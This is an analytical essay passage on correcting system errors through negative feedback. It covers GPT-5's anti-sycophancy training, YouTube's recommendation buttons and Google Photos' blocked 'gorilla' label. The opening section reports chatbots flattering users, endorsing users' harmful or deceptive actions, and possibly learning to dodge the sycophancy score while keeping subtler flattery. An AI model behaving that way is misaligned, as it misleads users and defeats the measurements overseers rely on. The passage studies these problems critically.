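Later that year OpenAI tried a method much closer to explicit negative feedback. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), OpenAI scored the model's answers in conversations typical of real use for sycophancy, then used the score as a reward signal in training. On OpenAI's test, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the GPT-4o then in use to 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model. In early measurements on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common with free users and 75% less common with paying users.

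This is the only chatbot correction described here in which the developer is known to have penalised the error itself, and the error was one of meaning. The drop in real conversations is encouraging because those prompts were not part of the training. But GPT-5 is a new model rather than a corrected copy of GPT-4o, so some of the difference may have other causes. OpenAI also did the scoring, and if it used similar criteria in training and testing, the model may have learned to avoid the flattery that the scoring detects while keeping subtler forms.

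An independent 2025 study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models still endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when those actions involved deception or other harm to someone else. This is consistent with OpenAI's figures, because a model can flatter much less than its predecessor and still flatter more than a person would.

Some users thought OpenAI had gone too far in reducing sycophancy. After the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, many complained that it was cold, and within days OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o for paying users. It soon made GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question", and said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The complaints show that people missed the old manner, but not that the new model was too critical. A test for over-correction would need to count how often the model disagrees with users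 who are right. OpenAI's published scores measured only excessive agreement, so a model that always disagreed with users could score very well.

### YouTube's "dislike" and "not interested" buttons

Recommendation systems have collected negative feedback from the public for longer than chatbots have. YouTube users who see an unwanted video can press "Dislike" or "Not interested", tell the site not to recommend the channel, or delete the video from their watch history. The error to correct is that the system recommends similar videos again. This feedback is about one user's preferences and need not change what anyone else sees.

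The Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for an open internet, tested these controls in a randomised study, *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022). The study used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension that added a "Stop recommending" button to YouTube videos. The extension assigned each volunteer to a group, which determined whether pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in a control group, nothing.

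The researchers looked at what YouTube recommended next. The volunteers saw more than 500 million recommendations, too many to judge by hand, so assistants judged the similarity of about 44,000 pairs of videos, and a model trained on their judgements estimated the rest. The researchers counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the user had rejected. The table shows how many bad recommendations each kind of feedback prevented, relative to the control group.

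| Feedback sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

This study has the strongest design of the five cases because its control group let the researchers distinguish the effect of feedback from changes in what people watched. The two feedback options that best let users express an opinion about a video had the least effect. The most effective option works more like a filter, since YouTube can apply it by leaving out everything from one channel.

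YouTube objected that its controls do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could trap viewers in an echo chamber. The objection is reasonable, because Mozilla assumed that users who clicked "Not interested" wanted to avoid similar videos, when they might have meant "not this video", "not this subject" or "not today". In YouTube's view, recommending a similar video may not be an error. Still, someone who rejects a violent video probably hopes to see fewer like it, and the buttons offer no way to say so.

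A later audit found one of the same buttons far more effective. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick used automated accounts instead of people. Each account first watched many videos on one topic, which filled its homepage with that topic, and then tried one method of removing those recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" on recommended videos worked best, removing an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage. It had little effect on the recommendations shown beside a video while it plays.

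The difference between 11% and 88% probably has more to do with the users than with changes at YouTube. The automated accounts pressed the button repeatedly on a single topic and had little other history. Mozilla's volunteers used real accounts, where a few clicks had to outweigh everything else they had watched. A volunteer who rejected one boxing video and then watched another gave YouTube conflicting feedback. The two studies also measured different things (similar videos in one, a topic's share of the homepage in the other), so the percentages are not directly comparable.

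The studies suggest that negative feedback can work on a recommender if it is persistent and consistent, and that ordinary users' feedback is often neither. Many people never give any; in a survey of 300 American adults that accompanied the 2023 audit, 44% did not know that the "Not interested" button existed. Neither study shows whether the system stopped tending to recommend the unwanted videos or only ranked them lower temporarily. YouTube may also have changed the system since.

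### The blocked label in Google Photos

Google Photos sorts users' pictures by what they show. In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that it had labelled photos of him and a friend as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label.

Google's block filtered the image classifier's output and gave the classifier itself no feedback. It guaranteed that nobody would see the label again, which no amount of training could have done, but it also hid the label when it was correct. The classifier's next-best guess could have been almost as offensive, which may be why Google blocked related labels too.

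In January 2018 *Wired* tested Google Photos on more than 40,000 pictures, many of animals. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it had blocked these terms. At the time, other Google products, including an image-recognition service for businesses, offered the gorilla category, so the company could still recognise the animals.

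*The New York Times* repeated the test in May 2023 with 44 images. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the images included all of them. Apple's photo app failed in the same way. A Google spokesman said the company had decided that the benefit of such labels did not outweigh the risk of harm. Google has since added a Gemini-based search feature to Google Photos, so the 2023 result may no longer hold.

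The block does little harm to most people, who have few pictures of apes, while a single repetition of the original mistake would be deeply insulting. Suppression may well have been the right choice in 2015, but it is less clear why it was still in place eight years later. Two former employees told *The New York Times* that the training data had contained too few photos of Black people. If that is true, adding more such photos to the training data might correct the error itself.

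Google may have applied that remedy and kept the block as a precaution, or it may have left the classifier unchanged. An outsider searching for "gorilla" gets no results in either case, so only someone with access to the labels behind the block could test whether the classifier still makes the mistake.
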